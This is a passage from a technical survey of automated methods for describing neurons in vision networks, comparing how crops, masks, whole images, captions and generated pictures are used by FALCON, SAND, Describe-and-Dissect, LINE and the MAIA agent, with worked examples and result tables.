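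Kalibhat and colleagues also tried FALCON on earlier layers of the ordinary ResNet-50. The first layers gave colours and geometric patterns. Towards the end of the network, the crops became larger and the words more specific, as one would expect because receptive fields grow with depth. Whole-image methods get this progression wrong when they call a filter that detects blue "underwater".

### Masking in SAND

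Most objects aren't rectangular, so a rectangular crop usually includes some of their surroundings. If a neuron responds to handrails and a rail 10 pixels wide runs diagonally across an area of 100 × 100 pixels, the smallest upright rectangle around the rail contains the whole area, of which the rail fills about 14%. The crop also includes the stairs, and CLIP may well match it to them rather than to the rail. The same problem arises with two separate regions, since a crop that contains both headlamps of a car also contains the radiator grille.

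*SAND* (Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) masks the inactive parts of the image instead of cropping them out. The mask follows the outline of the active region, so it can keep the handrail and hide the stairs. CLIP then matches the masked images with words, as in CLIP-Dissect. Srinivas and colleagues argue that this also shows how a neuron recognises an object. If a neuron helps to identify dogs by responding to their ears, the mask leaves the ears visible, whereas the whole image suggests only "dog".

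Crops and masks also treat size differently. A region 50 pixels wide must be enlarged about 4.5 times to fill a 224-pixel input, which turns stripes 4 pixels wide into bands of 18 pixels. CLIP might label these as a zebra or a window blind when the neuron responds to something more like corduroy. The neuron may even stop responding to its own crop, because its filters stay the same size while the pattern grows. A mask keeps the stripes at their original size and position, but the region fills only 5% of the masked image, so CLIP has little visible content to use and may miss small details that enlargement would have made clearer.

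CLIP learned from ordinary pictures with captions, few of which can have been blank except for an irregular patch, so when given a masked image it may respond to the outline of the visible patch as well as to its contents. MILAN avoids this by applying its mask to the encoder's maps, but it can do so only because it has a captioner trained for that input.

Cropping and masking both remove the surroundings of the active region. The layer 3 neuron from the first section would be as hard to interpret from masked images as it was from crops, because its canine theme is clear only from the whole images.

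To compare SAND with earlier methods, Srinivas and colleagues turned each description into pictures with Stable Diffusion, showed the pictures to the network and counted how many activated the neuron as strongly as the top 0.1% of its usual inputs. If the pictures were no better than a random draw from those inputs, the share would be 0.001. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the shares were:

| Layer | SAND | CLIP-Dissect | Network Dissection | MILAN |
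|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.239 | 0.154 | 0.177 | 0.143 |
| Layer 2 | 0.158 | 0.143 | 0.110 | 0.080 |
| Layer 3 | 0.149 | 0.102 | 0.091 | 0.077 |
| Layer 4 | 0.381 | 0.228 | 0.119 | 0.082 |
| All layers | 0.232 | 0.157 | 0.124 | 0.096 |

SAND leads in every row, but the lead is clear only in layer 4. In layer 1 the standard errors are 0.040 for SAND and 0.028 for Network Dissection, so the difference of 0.062 between them could be chance. In layer 2 SAND and CLIP-Dissect are nearly tied. This is a little surprising, because if the main benefit of masking were to stop colour filters from being called "underwater", that benefit should be clearest in the early layers.

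Knowing the region is clearly not enough by itself. Network Dissection and MILAN both use it, but over all layers both do worse than CLIP-Dissect, which ignores it. Their vocabulary is a likely reason, since Network Dissection has only the concepts in Broden and MILAN's captioner tends to produce vague phrases. Network Dissection does better than CLIP-Dissect only in layer 1, where a few colours and textures are enough to describe many neurons, and the difference is smaller than the margin of error. SAND draws on a list of more than 190,000 words and short phrases, taken from product data and image captions. Part of its lead may come from better words, and the table can't separate that from the effect of the mask.

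### Crops placed by Grad-CAM

Sannomiya and Hotta came close to isolating the effect of cropping when they replaced WWW's central square with one centred on the peak of a Grad-CAM heat map. With a word list of about 80,000 nouns from WordNet, a large dictionary database, the new crop raised the F1-score on the output neurons of a ResNet-50 from 42.62 to 45.83 out of 100. They also tried a different measure of similarity between image and text, but it did not improve the F1-score, which was 42.42 with the new measure alone and 45.77 with both changes.

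The gain is modest and depends on the word list. When the list held only the 1,000 class names, the two changes together lowered the F1-score slightly, from 77.53 to 76.98. Background in the picture rarely leads to a wrong word when the list is that short, but a list of 80,000 words nearly always includes a noun for whatever else is in the picture.

We cannot conclude that such crops improve descriptions of neurons inside the network. FALCON uses Grad-CAM to find the image regions that contribute to the neuron's activation. Sannomiya and Hotta do not specify which value their heat map is computed for, only that the crop keeps "class-relevant features". They also crop the images before selecting each neuron's top images, so the crop of a given image appears to be the same for every neuron.

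The heat map for a class is a sum of all the maps in a layer, weighted by their contribution to that class, and it can peak where a particular neuron is inactive. In the carton neuron example, if the network classifies the picture as a tabby cat, the heat map for that class will probably peak on the cat's face. A square centred there keeps the cat and may cut off most of the carton, which makes the wrong label more likely than it was with the whole image.

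The experiment could not have shown this, because it used only output neurons. Each is the score for one class, so evidence for the class and evidence for the neuron are the same. For a neuron in layer 2 or 3, the crop would have to be based on the neuron's own activation map or a heat map computed for that neuron.

### What the active region leaves out

Even the neuron's own map can highlight the wrong pixels, or too few of them. It shows where the neuron's output is high, but in a late layer the pixels responsible for that output are spread over a much larger area. Each position in the last map of a ResNet-50 corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. If influence follows the bell curve that Kim and colleagues fitted, only about 4% of the influence on the central position comes from inside that square. Active regions usually cover several positions, so they include more of the influential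 pixels, but a tight crop or mask can still hide most of what the neuron was responding to.

Region-based methods can still describe some global concepts. If a neuron is active across the whole picture, the crop is nearly the whole picture, and a region-based method can describe an underwater scene as well as any other. The difficult neurons are active in one place but respond to something that extends beyond it, like the neuron for grass near animals. From the active patch alone, nobody can tell such a neuron from a plain grass detector.

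Bai and colleagues make this objection to FALCON, saying it is largely restricted to local concepts because it relies only on crops. They add that Kalibhat and colleagues noted the problem themselves. However, the limitations Kalibhat and colleagues list in their paper are different, such as the need for a vision–language model familiar with the subject matter. They present cropping as an advantage because it lets them divide one picture among several neurons and name, for instance, an aircraft's nose and tail separately.

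In FALCON's user study, participants chose its words as the best description 86% of the time, against 13% for MILAN and almost never for Network Dissection. But the study wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because participants compared the words with FALCON's own crops, and someone who sees only a patch of grass will accept "grass" as the description.

The restriction matters most when someone uses the descriptions to draw conclusions about the network. Kalibhat and colleagues looked at images that a classifier had mislabeled and listed the words for the features that contributed most to each answer. From two of these images, a pillow and a hammer, they concluded that training had led the network to ignore "global object information" and decide by local attributes. That may be true, but the words came from crops, so they would have described local attributes even if the network had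 used the whole object.

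## Combining whole images with crops

A filter that probably detects blue, such as the one CLIP-Dissect labelled "underwater", is easier to describe from crops, while the canine theme of the layer 3 neuron is clear only from whole images. Describe-and-Dissect, which Bai and colleagues first released in March 2024, is the fullest attempt to provide both kinds of evidence. It adds crops to the probing dataset and selects the crops and whole images that activate the neuron most. A captioning model describes the selected images, and a language model turns the captions into candidate descriptions of the neuron.

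### Finding the active region with Otsu's method

The method first ranks the whole images by the neuron's response. For each of the top images, it then determines which positions in the activation map count as active, using a rule that Nobuyuki Otsu published in 1979 for separating the dark and light parts of a greyscale image.

The rule tries every possible threshold. Each one splits the map's values into a background group below the threshold and a foreground group above it, and the rule scores the split by its between-class variance:

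σ² = W_b · W_f · (μ_b − μ_f)²

Here W_b and W_f are the shares of the map's positions in the background and the foreground, and μ_b and μ_f are the two groups' mean values. The rule picks the threshold with the highest score. The squared difference raises the score when the two means are far apart. The product W_b·W_f is largest when the groups are equal in size, so it lowers the score of a threshold that cuts off a single extreme value.

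In an invented 4 × 4 map, a 2 × 2 block in one corner has the value 9 and the other twelve positions have the value 1, so the mean is 3. Two levels can be split in only one way, which scores 0.75 × 0.25 × 8² = 12 and makes the corner the active region.

With three activation levels, the middle level can count as either foreground or background. Suppose two of the twelve quiet positions rise from 1 to 4. Counting them as foreground scores 9.4 and counting them as background scores 10.5, so the rule makes them background, even though the neuron responds four times as strongly there as at the other ten.

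MILAN sets its threshold using the neuron's activations on many images, so an image with only weak responses may have no active region. Otsu's threshold depends only on the map itself, so every map has an active region unless all its values are identical, even if the neuron responds almost equally everywhere.

### From the active region to a crop

The active positions form one or more connected patches. The method traces the outline, or contour, of each patch and draws the smallest upright rectangle around it, its bounding box. It then scales each box up to the image's resolution and takes the region inside as one crop.

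The kitten in its carton, from the previous section, has a less tidy map. The best threshold lies between 2 and 3, with a between-class variance of 3.9, and it makes ten of the 16 pixels active. The box around them covers the bottom three rows, so the crop keeps all ten carton pixels but only two of the four cat pixels and none of the wall. A captioning model might still mention a cat, but the carton now fills most of the frame.

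Bounding boxes can overlap even when the patches inside them do not touch. If an L-shaped patch runs down the left edge and along the bottom of a 4 × 4 map, its box covers the whole map, including a separate 2 × 2 patch in the top right corner. Bai and colleagues discard crops that overlap too much, measuring overlap by intersection over union, which is 4/16 = 0.25 in this example.

The paper prints the overlap limit as 4, which must be a mistake, because intersection over union is at most 1, for identical boxes, and a limit of 4 would never remove anything. It may be a misprint for a decimal such as 0.4, or it may belong to another setting. For repeating the step, the released code is a better source for the value than the paper. With a limit of 0.4, both crops in the L-shaped example would survive, although one contains the other.

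### How crops and whole images compete

The method adds the crops to the probing dataset and runs each one through the network as a separate image, so the neuron's response to a crop is computed afresh rather than taken from the earlier activation map. It then ranks crops and whole images together by mean activation and keeps the top K.

The invented map with the active corner has a mean of 3 for the whole image. Suppose the corner, cut out and enlarged, produces a map with a mean of 7. This is lower than the corner's original 9, perhaps because the enlarged pattern matches the filter less well, but the crop still ranks well above the whole image.

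Suppose another neuron has a nearly flat map, with twelve positions at 5.9 and a corner at 6.3. The mean is 6, and the between-class variance is only 0.03, but Otsu's method still selects the corner. If the neuron responds to something spread across the whole scene, the corner alone contains little of it, and the crop's mean might be 4, so the whole image still scores higher.

The next table gives invented mean values for three pictures and one crop from each. Neuron A responds to something small, and neuron B responds mostly to whole scenes.

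| Picture | Neuron A, whole image | Neuron A, crop | Neuron B, whole image | Neuron B, crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 5.3 |

If K is 3, the evidence for neuron A consists of two crops and one whole image, while neuron B has two whole images and one crop. The design's most attractive feature is that each neuron's responses determine this mix, so nobody has to decide beforehand whether a neuron detects a local or a global concept.

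Running the crop through the network also roughly checks whether the active region is what the neuron responds to. FALCON sends the crop to CLIP without this check. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) finds that in vision transformers, the most active patch is often not what causes a feature to respond. These networks divide an image into patches and let every patch draw on information from all the others. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as many features, few of which are active at once. One feature seemed to detect open mouths, but it also needed the eyes and nose of a roaring face. A crop of the mouth alone would probably produce a weak response, so Describe-and-Dissect would select the whole face instead.

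### Where the competition goes wrong

The ranking favours crops that strongly activate the neuron, even when nobody can recognise what they show. If the canine neuron's active regions still produce a strong response after enlargement, their crops will outrank the whole images and, if there are enough of them, fill the top K. The captioning model would then receive only unrecognisable patches. Reserving, say, half the places for whole images would prevent this, but it would also add more background to the evidence for neurons that need only the crops.

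The blue filter has the opposite but milder problem. When a picture is blue all over, a crop is no bluer than the whole, so the two get about the same mean. Underwater scenes therefore keep many of their places. The crops can still help, because "blue" fits the captions of both whole images and crops while "underwater" fits only some of them, but the language model's description has to reflect this difference.

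Enlarging a crop affects some neurons more than others. Enlargement does not change colour, so a colour filter should respond to its crops almost at full strength. It does widen stripes, so a filter for fine stripes may hardly respond to an enlarged crop, which then drops out of the ranking while the whole image stays in. Cropping is therefore least likely to help with fine textures, even though a caption of the whole image is likely to name a striped shirt rather than the stripes.

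Bai and colleagues take crops only from the highest-ranking images, so a small object may never be cropped. In the first section's example of a neuron that detects red, the ladybird on white paper had a mean of 0.5 and the hazy pink sky a mean of 1. The ladybird might score 6 if it were cropped and enlarged, which would be higher than every sky in the dataset. But if the initial ranking also uses the mean, pink skies can fill the list of images to be cropped and leave the ladybird out. Choosing the images for cropping by their maximum activation, and using the mean only afterwards, would be safer.

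Splitting nearly flat maps does limited damage. If the neuron needs the whole scene, its crops score badly and drop out of the top K. If it detects a colour that fills the image, any patch shows that colour, so it hardly matters that Otsu's method picked one because of a tiny difference. But if a scene neuron responds to fragments nearly as strongly as to the whole scene, arbitrary fragments can fill its top K. Requiring a minimum between-class variance, set in proportion to the neuron's usual activations, would remove the least useful crops before the network processes them.

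A more serious problem is that one picture can fill several places in a neuron's list. In the table above, picture 1 takes two of neuron A's three places, once as a crop and once as a whole. A photograph of a harbour could likewise take four places in a list of ten, one as a whole and three as crops. If all four captions mention boats, the language model may treat boats as a common theme, although the evidence comes from one scene. An overlap limit does not help when the crops show separate parts of the same photograph. Allowing each photograph only one place would prevent the repetition, but then no picture could provide both a detail and its context.

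High activation may not even identify the most typical examples. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) shows three pictures for a feature associated with rice. As the activation increases from one picture to the next, the active region matches the concept less well, and in the picture with the strongest activation the feature responds to a shelf of a similar colour. The paper treats this response as spurious and filters the examples by how well the active region matches the groups into which the model's own representation divides the image. But the feature may simply detect the colour, since it responds more strongly to the shelf than to rice. In that case, the filter removes the most informative picture, whereas a crop of the shelf could help the captioning model identify the colour.

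### The evidence for cropping

Bai and colleagues support the use of crops mainly with the two examples from the first section: neuron 64 in layer 1 ("blue" from crops, "aquatic" from whole images) and neuron 120 in layer 3, the canine neuron. They show that either kind of evidence can mislead on its own, but not how often.

Bai and colleagues also ran the method without crops and showed the results for a few neurons beside those of the full method. The project page for *Describe-and-Dissect* shows one such comparison, for neuron 475 in layer 3. They say cropping "eliminates spurious features" and leads to more accurate candidates. They argue that it matters more for their method than for CLIP-Dissect, because a captioning model can mention anything in the picture, while a fixed list limits the possible errors. Sannomiya and Hotta's results fit this argument, since their crops helped with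 a list of 80,000 nouns but not with the 1,000 class names.

Still, the only evidence for this step is a set of selected, unscored examples. Bai and colleagues measured the effect of several other parts of the method, including the choice of language model and the final selection among candidates, but not the effect of cropping. The examples do not show how many descriptions improved, stayed the same or got worse. Neither do the human ratings of the complete method, because it used both crops and whole images for every neuron in that study.

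One of the paper's own failures is a reason for some caution, because it is the kind of mistake that crops should prevent. Neuron 515 in layer 3 probably detects animal ears, a very local concept, but its description leaves out the ears and adds that the animals are resting.

A proper test would describe the same neurons three times, using only whole images, only crops, and both. The number of images, the captioning model and all later steps would have to stay the same. Otherwise the version with both might do better only because it had more captions. A fourth version, with a fixed quota of crops, would show whether it helps to let the share of crops vary by neuron.

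The results would have to be reported separately for each layer, because an average across layers could hide opposite effects. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features in early layers are often active in only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so the whole image reveals little about them. The paper therefore displays the patches themselves. If convolutional networks behave similarly, crops should help most in layers 1 and 2. In later layers, where the active region may be hard to interpret without its surroundings, crops alone could do worse than whole images.

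A comparison of this kind exists for a related task. *Describe Anything* (2025) introduces a model that captions whatever region of an image a user marks. Its test asks whether a caption includes the right details about the region and leaves out wrong or irrelevant ones, with 892 questions in all. These are the scores, in per cent, for different inputs:

| Input | Right details included | Wrong details left out | Average |
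|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 32.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Tight crop | 43.5 | 76.6 | 60.1 |
| Whole image and tight crop, one after the other | 26.3 | 58.6 | 42.4 |
| Whole image and tight crop, linked | 45.7 | 80.6 | 63.2 |
| Crop with a margin | 47.3 | 83.6 | 65.4 |
| Whole image and crop with a margin, linked | 52.3 | 82.2 | 67.3 |

"Linked" means that the part of the model that processes the crop can look up information from the whole image at each stage. Without this link, the model did worse with both inputs than with either one alone, apparently because it could not work out how the two pictures belonged together.

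The margin made a surprisingly large difference. In the paper's example, the box is three times as wide and high as the tight one, so it covers up to nine times the area. Such a crop alone scored 65.4, more than the linked whole image and tight crop. Adding the whole image raised the average by only 1.9 points, because it brought in more of the right details but also slightly more of the wrong ones.

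These figures come from a model that describes a region somebody has already chosen, which is a different problem from finding out what a neuron detects. A wide crop around an animal's ear would include the rest of the head, which helps to identify the ear but also makes the caption "dog" more likely. Still, any test of the cropping step in Describe-and-Dissect should include a wider box, because it is a simple change. It might correct the description of the canine neuron without bringing back the whole background.

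### Other ways to combine the evidence

Describe-and-Dissect puts crops and whole images in one set. The captioning model processes each image separately, with no indication that one is a crop of another, and the language model receives the captions as a single list. Captions such as "a close-up of brown fur" and "two dogs on a beach" may come from the same photograph, but as Bai and colleagues describe the step, nothing in the list connects them.

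An alternative is to describe the crops and the whole images separately and then merge the two texts. The language model could be told that "brown fur" describes the region where the neuron is active and "dogs on a beach" describes the setting, and asked for a description that reflects this difference. WWW produces separate results for whole images and crops but does not merge them.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) merges texts in this way but uses only patches. A captioning model describes each patch separately, and a language model receives the captions with the feature's activation on each patch, on a scale from 0 to 10. For one feature in a set of bird photographs, the list includes a blue and white sky at 6, a green leaf at 6, a grassy field at 5 and a bird's feathers at 3. The scores improve on a plain list of captions because they indicate that the sky and the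 leaf matter more than the feathers. The feature might respond to the background behind a bird, but the prompt contains no captions of whole images, which could have confirmed or ruled this out.

Adding the context as text does not always help. *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Dense Blob Representations* (2024) compares two prompts for captioning a crop. One asks about the object's colour, appearance, size and style. The other supplies a caption of the full image and asks for a brief description of the object. The prompt without the caption gave better results, but it was the only one that asked for visual details, so the comparison does not show that the context did harm.

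The remaining option is to keep the image whole and mark the active region on it. This preserves the pattern's size and surroundings, and requires only one picture instead of two. *Describe Anything* notes that points, outlines and other markings can blend into a busy picture, especially around small objects, and that they make the image unlike the captioning model's training images. Its own model avoids these problems by taking the mask as a separate input, much as MILAN applies its mask inside the encoder.

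Bai and colleagues discuss highlighting only for the pictures they showed to human raters. They decided against it because they thought the crops provide similar information, and they point out that any highlighting requires further choices, such as the threshold and how to display the inactive parts.

More recent models seem able to use such markings. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) explain sparse-autoencoder features of vision transformers to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. For each example, it receives the original image, so that the colours remain visible, and a copy with an overlay that is red where the feature is most active and blue where it is least active. GPT-5.6-Terra then has to pick which of two new images activates the feature more. The two images are similar overall but differ strongly in activation, and guessing would be right half the time.

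The model chose correctly on 70.6% of 1,000 pairs of bird photographs with the overlay and on 67.0% with coloured outlines around the active patches. Gu and colleagues suggest that the overlay shows the difference between strong and weak activation more clearly. The gap is fairly small, given that the overlay scored 66.3% in their main experiment, which used 1,000 features of the same network instead of 200. An overlay cannot distinguish two properties that occupy the same patch, such as the colour and texture of a wing.

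Gu and colleagues did not test crops or unmarked whole images, so their results cannot show whether highlighting is better than what Describe-and-Dissect does. Their test would suit that comparison well because it scores an explanation by what it predicts about new images rather than by how well it fits the old ones.

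## Turning the images into a description

Describe-and-Dissect uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn BLIP's captions of the selected crops and whole images into five candidate descriptions. It then generates new images from each candidate and picks one mainly by how strongly its images activate the neuron.

### From captions to candidates

BLIP's captions contain many details unrelated to the neuron, and some repeat a phrase until they make no sense, so GPT-3.5 first shortens each caption to a simple label. Bai and colleagues then prompt it again for a concept of one to five words that covers "most, not necessarily all" of the similarities between the captions. They collect five answers for each neuron.

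The second prompt includes two worked examples. In one, four captions describe backgrounds with textures such as linen, the fifth describes a white windmill with a red door, and the correct answer is "multicolored textiles". This shows that one odd caption doesn't matter. In the other, the captions mention a red tractor, ottoman, dress, car and spool of cable, and the answer is "red-themed scenes". This wording seems to influence the results, because phrases such as "blue-themed scenes" and "green-themed imagery" recur in the published descriptions.

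Without the language model, the captions would be the candidate descriptions. Bai and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to the colour orange but is labelled "pile of oranges", which fits only one of its images. They show such failures but did not count them.

Bai and colleagues measured the effect of one change to the captioning step, replacing BLIP's captions with single words. CLIP picked the best of 20,000 common words for each picture, and the rest of the method stayed the same. On the output neurons of a ResNet-50, the average similarity between the description and the correct class name was almost the same with single words (0.758) as with captions (0.760). But this is an easy test for single words, since every output neuron detects something that has a name. For neurons inside the network, Bai and colleagues report that single words were too limited and that GPT-3.5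 sometimes found nothing the words had in common, though they support this only with examples.

### Ranking the candidates by the neuron's responses

Stable Diffusion draws ten pictures of each candidate, 50 in all. The network processes them, and the method ranks all 50 by the neuron's mean activation, with rank 1 for the strongest. For each candidate, it takes the five best ranks r and averages their squares:

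s = (r₁² + r₂² + r₃² + r₄² + r₅²) / 5

The candidate with the lowest s comes first and the one with the highest comes fifth. The final score combines this position with c, the average CLIP similarity between the candidate's ten pictures and the neuron's original top images:

score = (5 − position) · c

Take the carton neuron again, whose top images show cats sitting in cartons. Suppose that two of its candidates have these invented results and that the other three do worse:

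| Candidate | Best five ranks | s | Position | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cardboard cartons" | 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 22 | 1 | 0.60 | 4 × 0.60 = 2.40 |
| "cats in boxes" | 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 55 | 2 | 0.78 | 3 × 0.78 = 2.34 |

"Cardboard cartons" wins narrowly. If c for "cats in boxes" were above 0.80, that candidate would win even though its pictures activate the neuron less. Its pictures resemble the originals more because they also contain cats, so the similarity term can bring back the coincidence that the new pictures were supposed to remove.

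The values of s only determine the candidates' order, so the first two get factors of 4 and 3 whether their s values are 22 and 23 or 22 and 900. The second candidate overtakes the first only if its similarity is more than a third higher. The last candidate always scores zero.

Only a candidate's best five pictures count, so a few that Stable Diffusion draws badly don't count against it. Squaring the ranks works against this, because one poor rank among the five can outweigh several good ones. Ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 have a lower mean than 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 (6 against 7), but a higher mean square (86 against 51).

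The candidates are ranked only against one another, so one always wins, even if none of the 50 pictures activates the neuron much. Comparing the winner's activations with those for ordinary photographs would reveal such cases with almost no extra work.

Bai and colleagues generate new pictures to test whether the neuron detects a concept or the two merely coincide in the probing dataset. This works if the generator can draw one thing without the other, as it can with cartons and cats. It's less likely to work for the filter that detects blue, because generated underwater scenes will probably be as blue as real ones. They may well activate the filter more than pictures of blue objects on a white table, and the test would then confirm the wrong label.

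### How much the selection step helps

To measure the benefit of this step, Bai and colleagues asked people to rate descriptions from 1 to 5, with and without it. Without it, the method simply uses the first candidate. The ratings cover 50 neurons from each of four layers of a ResNet-50:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 3.54 | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.02 | 3.84 |
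| Selected candidate | 3.54 | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.13 | 3.97 |

The step improved the average by 0.13. Judging by the spread of ratings in Bai and colleagues' larger study, this is roughly one and a half to two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. In one of the better examples, the description of a layer 2 neuron changed from "visual elements" to "colorful festive settings". Layer 1 did not improve, and Bai and colleagues suggest that its candidates are too similar for the choice between them to matter.

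These ratings may understate the benefit. Raters who judge by the top-activating images would also accept "cats in boxes" for the carton neuron, and the selection step should correct that kind of error.

The choice of scoring rule seems to matter little. In a separate set of 276 ratings, the plain mean of all ten ranks received an average rating of 3.95, the squared ranks alone 3.91, and the published combination with CLIP similarity 3.93. Bai and colleagues conclude that the method does not depend on the rule. If so, the plain mean looks preferable, since it is the simplest and doesn't score pictures higher for resembling the originals.

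### What captions leave out

The method has a more basic limitation because it turns the pictures into text before identifying what they have in common. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore probably cannot detect purely visual features, such as contrast or spatial patterns.

A filter might respond to edges rising from left to right. Its top images could show a roof, a ski slope and a staircase, with captions like "a house with a red roof", "a man skiing down a hill" and "a woman on the stairs". None of these captions mentions the edge that the pictures share. GPT-3.5 might therefore suggest "outdoor activities", and the selection step can't correct this because it only chooses among the five candidates. Captions leave out such details because people rarely mention which way a line runs or which half of a picture is darker. People often mention colours, which is probably why the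 method works better on colour filters.

Two of the published examples fit this explanation. Neuron 1880 in layer 4 of the ResNet-50 probably detects line patterns, but the lines are part of natural scenery and the description doesn't mention them. For neuron 402 in layer 2, with the small images of CIFAR-100 as the probing dataset, Describe-and-Dissect gave "blue-themed designs", while MILAN gave "spots of the color white", CLIP-Dissect "dots" and Network Dissection "dotted". The last three methods work in different ways but all describe spots, and only Describe-and-Dissect, which relies on captions of whole pictures and crops, misses them. MILAN also writes sentences, but its captioner was trained on people's descriptions of highlighted regions, which did mention spots and lines.

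### LINE's loop of guesses and tests

LINE (Zaigrajew et al., 2026) keeps a list of scored concepts and uses a language model to generate new ones based on the scores so far. It doesn't use captions or crops.

To start the scoreboard, the method runs 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes through the network. It lists the names of the five classes whose photographs activate the neuron most, then adds five random class names so that the search doesn't start too narrowly. It then tests all ten names on generated pictures so that their scores can be compared with those of later concepts.

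In each of the ten rounds, Llama 3.1 8B reads the scoreboard and proposes one new concept of up to three words. Stable Diffusion XL then generates five realistic photos of it with varied angles and lighting. LINE records the neuron's average activation on these whole images as the concept's score on the scoreboard. After the last round, Llama proposes a broader concept that unites the three best, and LINE tests this too. The concept with the highest score becomes the description.

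Zaigrajew and colleagues publish the full record for one neuron near the output of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. Its scoreboard began with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72, "barbell" at 0.62 and "parallel bars" at 0.35, followed by six weaker concepts. The search then went like this:

| Round | Proposed concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars (already listed) | 0.35 |
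| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell (already listed) | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell (already listed) | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

"Weightlifting" is clearly better than anything on the original list, and a method limited to the ImageNet classes would have missed it. But three of the ten rounds repeated a concept that already had a score, and the rounds after the third stayed almost entirely with weights and bars. The search didn't explain why pool tables activate the neuron more than barbells do. Gyms and pool halls are both indoor places for recreation, which could well matter to a network that classifies scenes, but the search never tried a concept of that kind.

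Llama 3.1 receives no images, so it has to infer visual features from the names of things. One of the examples in its prompt lists a football, a ladybird, dice and a dalmatian with high scores and gives "polka dots" as the answer. In principle, LINE can therefore find a visual pattern that no caption would mention. However, the image generator must also be able to draw that pattern. "Weighted axis" may have scored badly because Stable Diffusion XL has no clear representation of one. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that for such abstract concepts, the lighting and camera angle often affected the picture more than the concept did. For a filter that detects edges in one direction, a random camera angle would make the test even less reliable.

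### LINE compared with Describe-and-Dissect

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 neurons from a late layer of each network. They used the same two measures as for CLIP-Dissect: AUC, which relies on generated pictures, and the correlation, which relies on real photographs. The table gives the correlation multiplied by ten, as they do:

| Network and training data | AUC, LINE | AUC, Describe-and-Dissect | Correlation × 10, LINE | Correlation × 10, Describe-and-Dissect |
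|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

LINE has the higher AUC in every row. This is expected because LINE searches for the concept whose generated pictures activate the neuron most, and AUC also depends on how strongly generated pictures activate the neuron. Describe-and-Dissect also tests its candidates on generated pictures, but it has only five candidates, while LINE can test up to 21 concepts and keep the best.

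LINE and the AUC test use the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different one, FLUX.1, its AUC on the ImageNet ResNet-50 fell from 0.97 to 0.95. The shared generator explains little of LINE's lead, but LINE still has the advantage of optimising for generated pictures in general.

Much of LINE's lead comes from its starting list, the names of the classes that the network learned to recognise. These are good candidates for what the network's late neurons detect. If LINE returned the best concept on its initial scoreboard, without any rounds, it would still reach 0.92 on the same network, compared with 0.85 for Describe-and-Dissect. Across all networks, only about a quarter of LINE's final descriptions came from the language model.

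On real photographs, LINE scores higher for both networks trained on ImageNet, and Describe-and-Dissect scores higher for both trained on Places365. By a rough calculation, only the gap for the Places365 ResNet-50, 0.57 against 0.36, is clearly larger than chance would produce with 100 neurons.

The starting list may also explain this pattern, since it names objects and animals, while a Places365 network learns scenes. LINE labelled one of that ResNet-50's neurons "miniskirt", with "washbasin" as the runner-up. CLIP-Dissect labelled it "bathroom", which had a higher AUC than LINE's label (0.97 against 0.88). Describe-and-Dissect starts from captions of pictures that activate the neuron, so it is more likely to find a scene that isn't on any list.

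Zaigrajew and colleagues rank LINE first overall on the correlation, the measure that uses no generated pictures, with an average of 0.47 against 0.41 for Describe-and-Dissect. Those averages include two vision transformers, where a fault in Describe-and-Dissect's published cropping code affects the results. Over the four convolutional networks alone, the two methods are about equal, with Describe-and-Dissect averaging 0.58 and LINE 0.56. On AUC, LINE stays well ahead without the transformers, at 0.95 against 0.83.

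We can't tell from the comparison whether LINE is better because it has no crops, as Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect. It also has no captions, and it uses a different starting list, language model and number of concepts. They report that LINE has the higher AUC in earlier layers too, where crops should help most, but they give no correlations for those layers. It would be interesting to run LINE's loop with the five candidates from Describe-and-Dissect on its initial scoreboard, because the search would then begin with what the neuron's real top images show.

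### Agents that design their own experiments

LINE repeats the same test with different words. A person studying a neuron would also change the test itself, such as by removing one object from a picture and checking whether the activation falls. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) introduces MAIA, a system that works this way. It is an agent, meaning that a model (here GPT-4V, which can process images) decides what to do next based on earlier results.

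In MAIA, GPT-4V writes short Python programs that call a set of tools. The tools can fetch the 15 ImageNet pictures that activate the neuron most, generate pictures from a prompt, edit a picture, and return the neuron's activations with images that highlight the most active regions. In the published examples, MAIA compares a bow tie on a pet with one on a child, and adds antelope horns to a horse. It can also have a second copy of GPT-4V describe the pictures without information about the earlier experiments, so the descriptions are less likely to be biased toward the current guess.

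Such edits suit the neurons that are hardest to describe from crops. For the neuron that responds to grass near animals, an agent could remove the animals and leave the grass. The drop in activation would show how much the neuron depends on the surrounding animals, which neither a crop nor a caption can establish.

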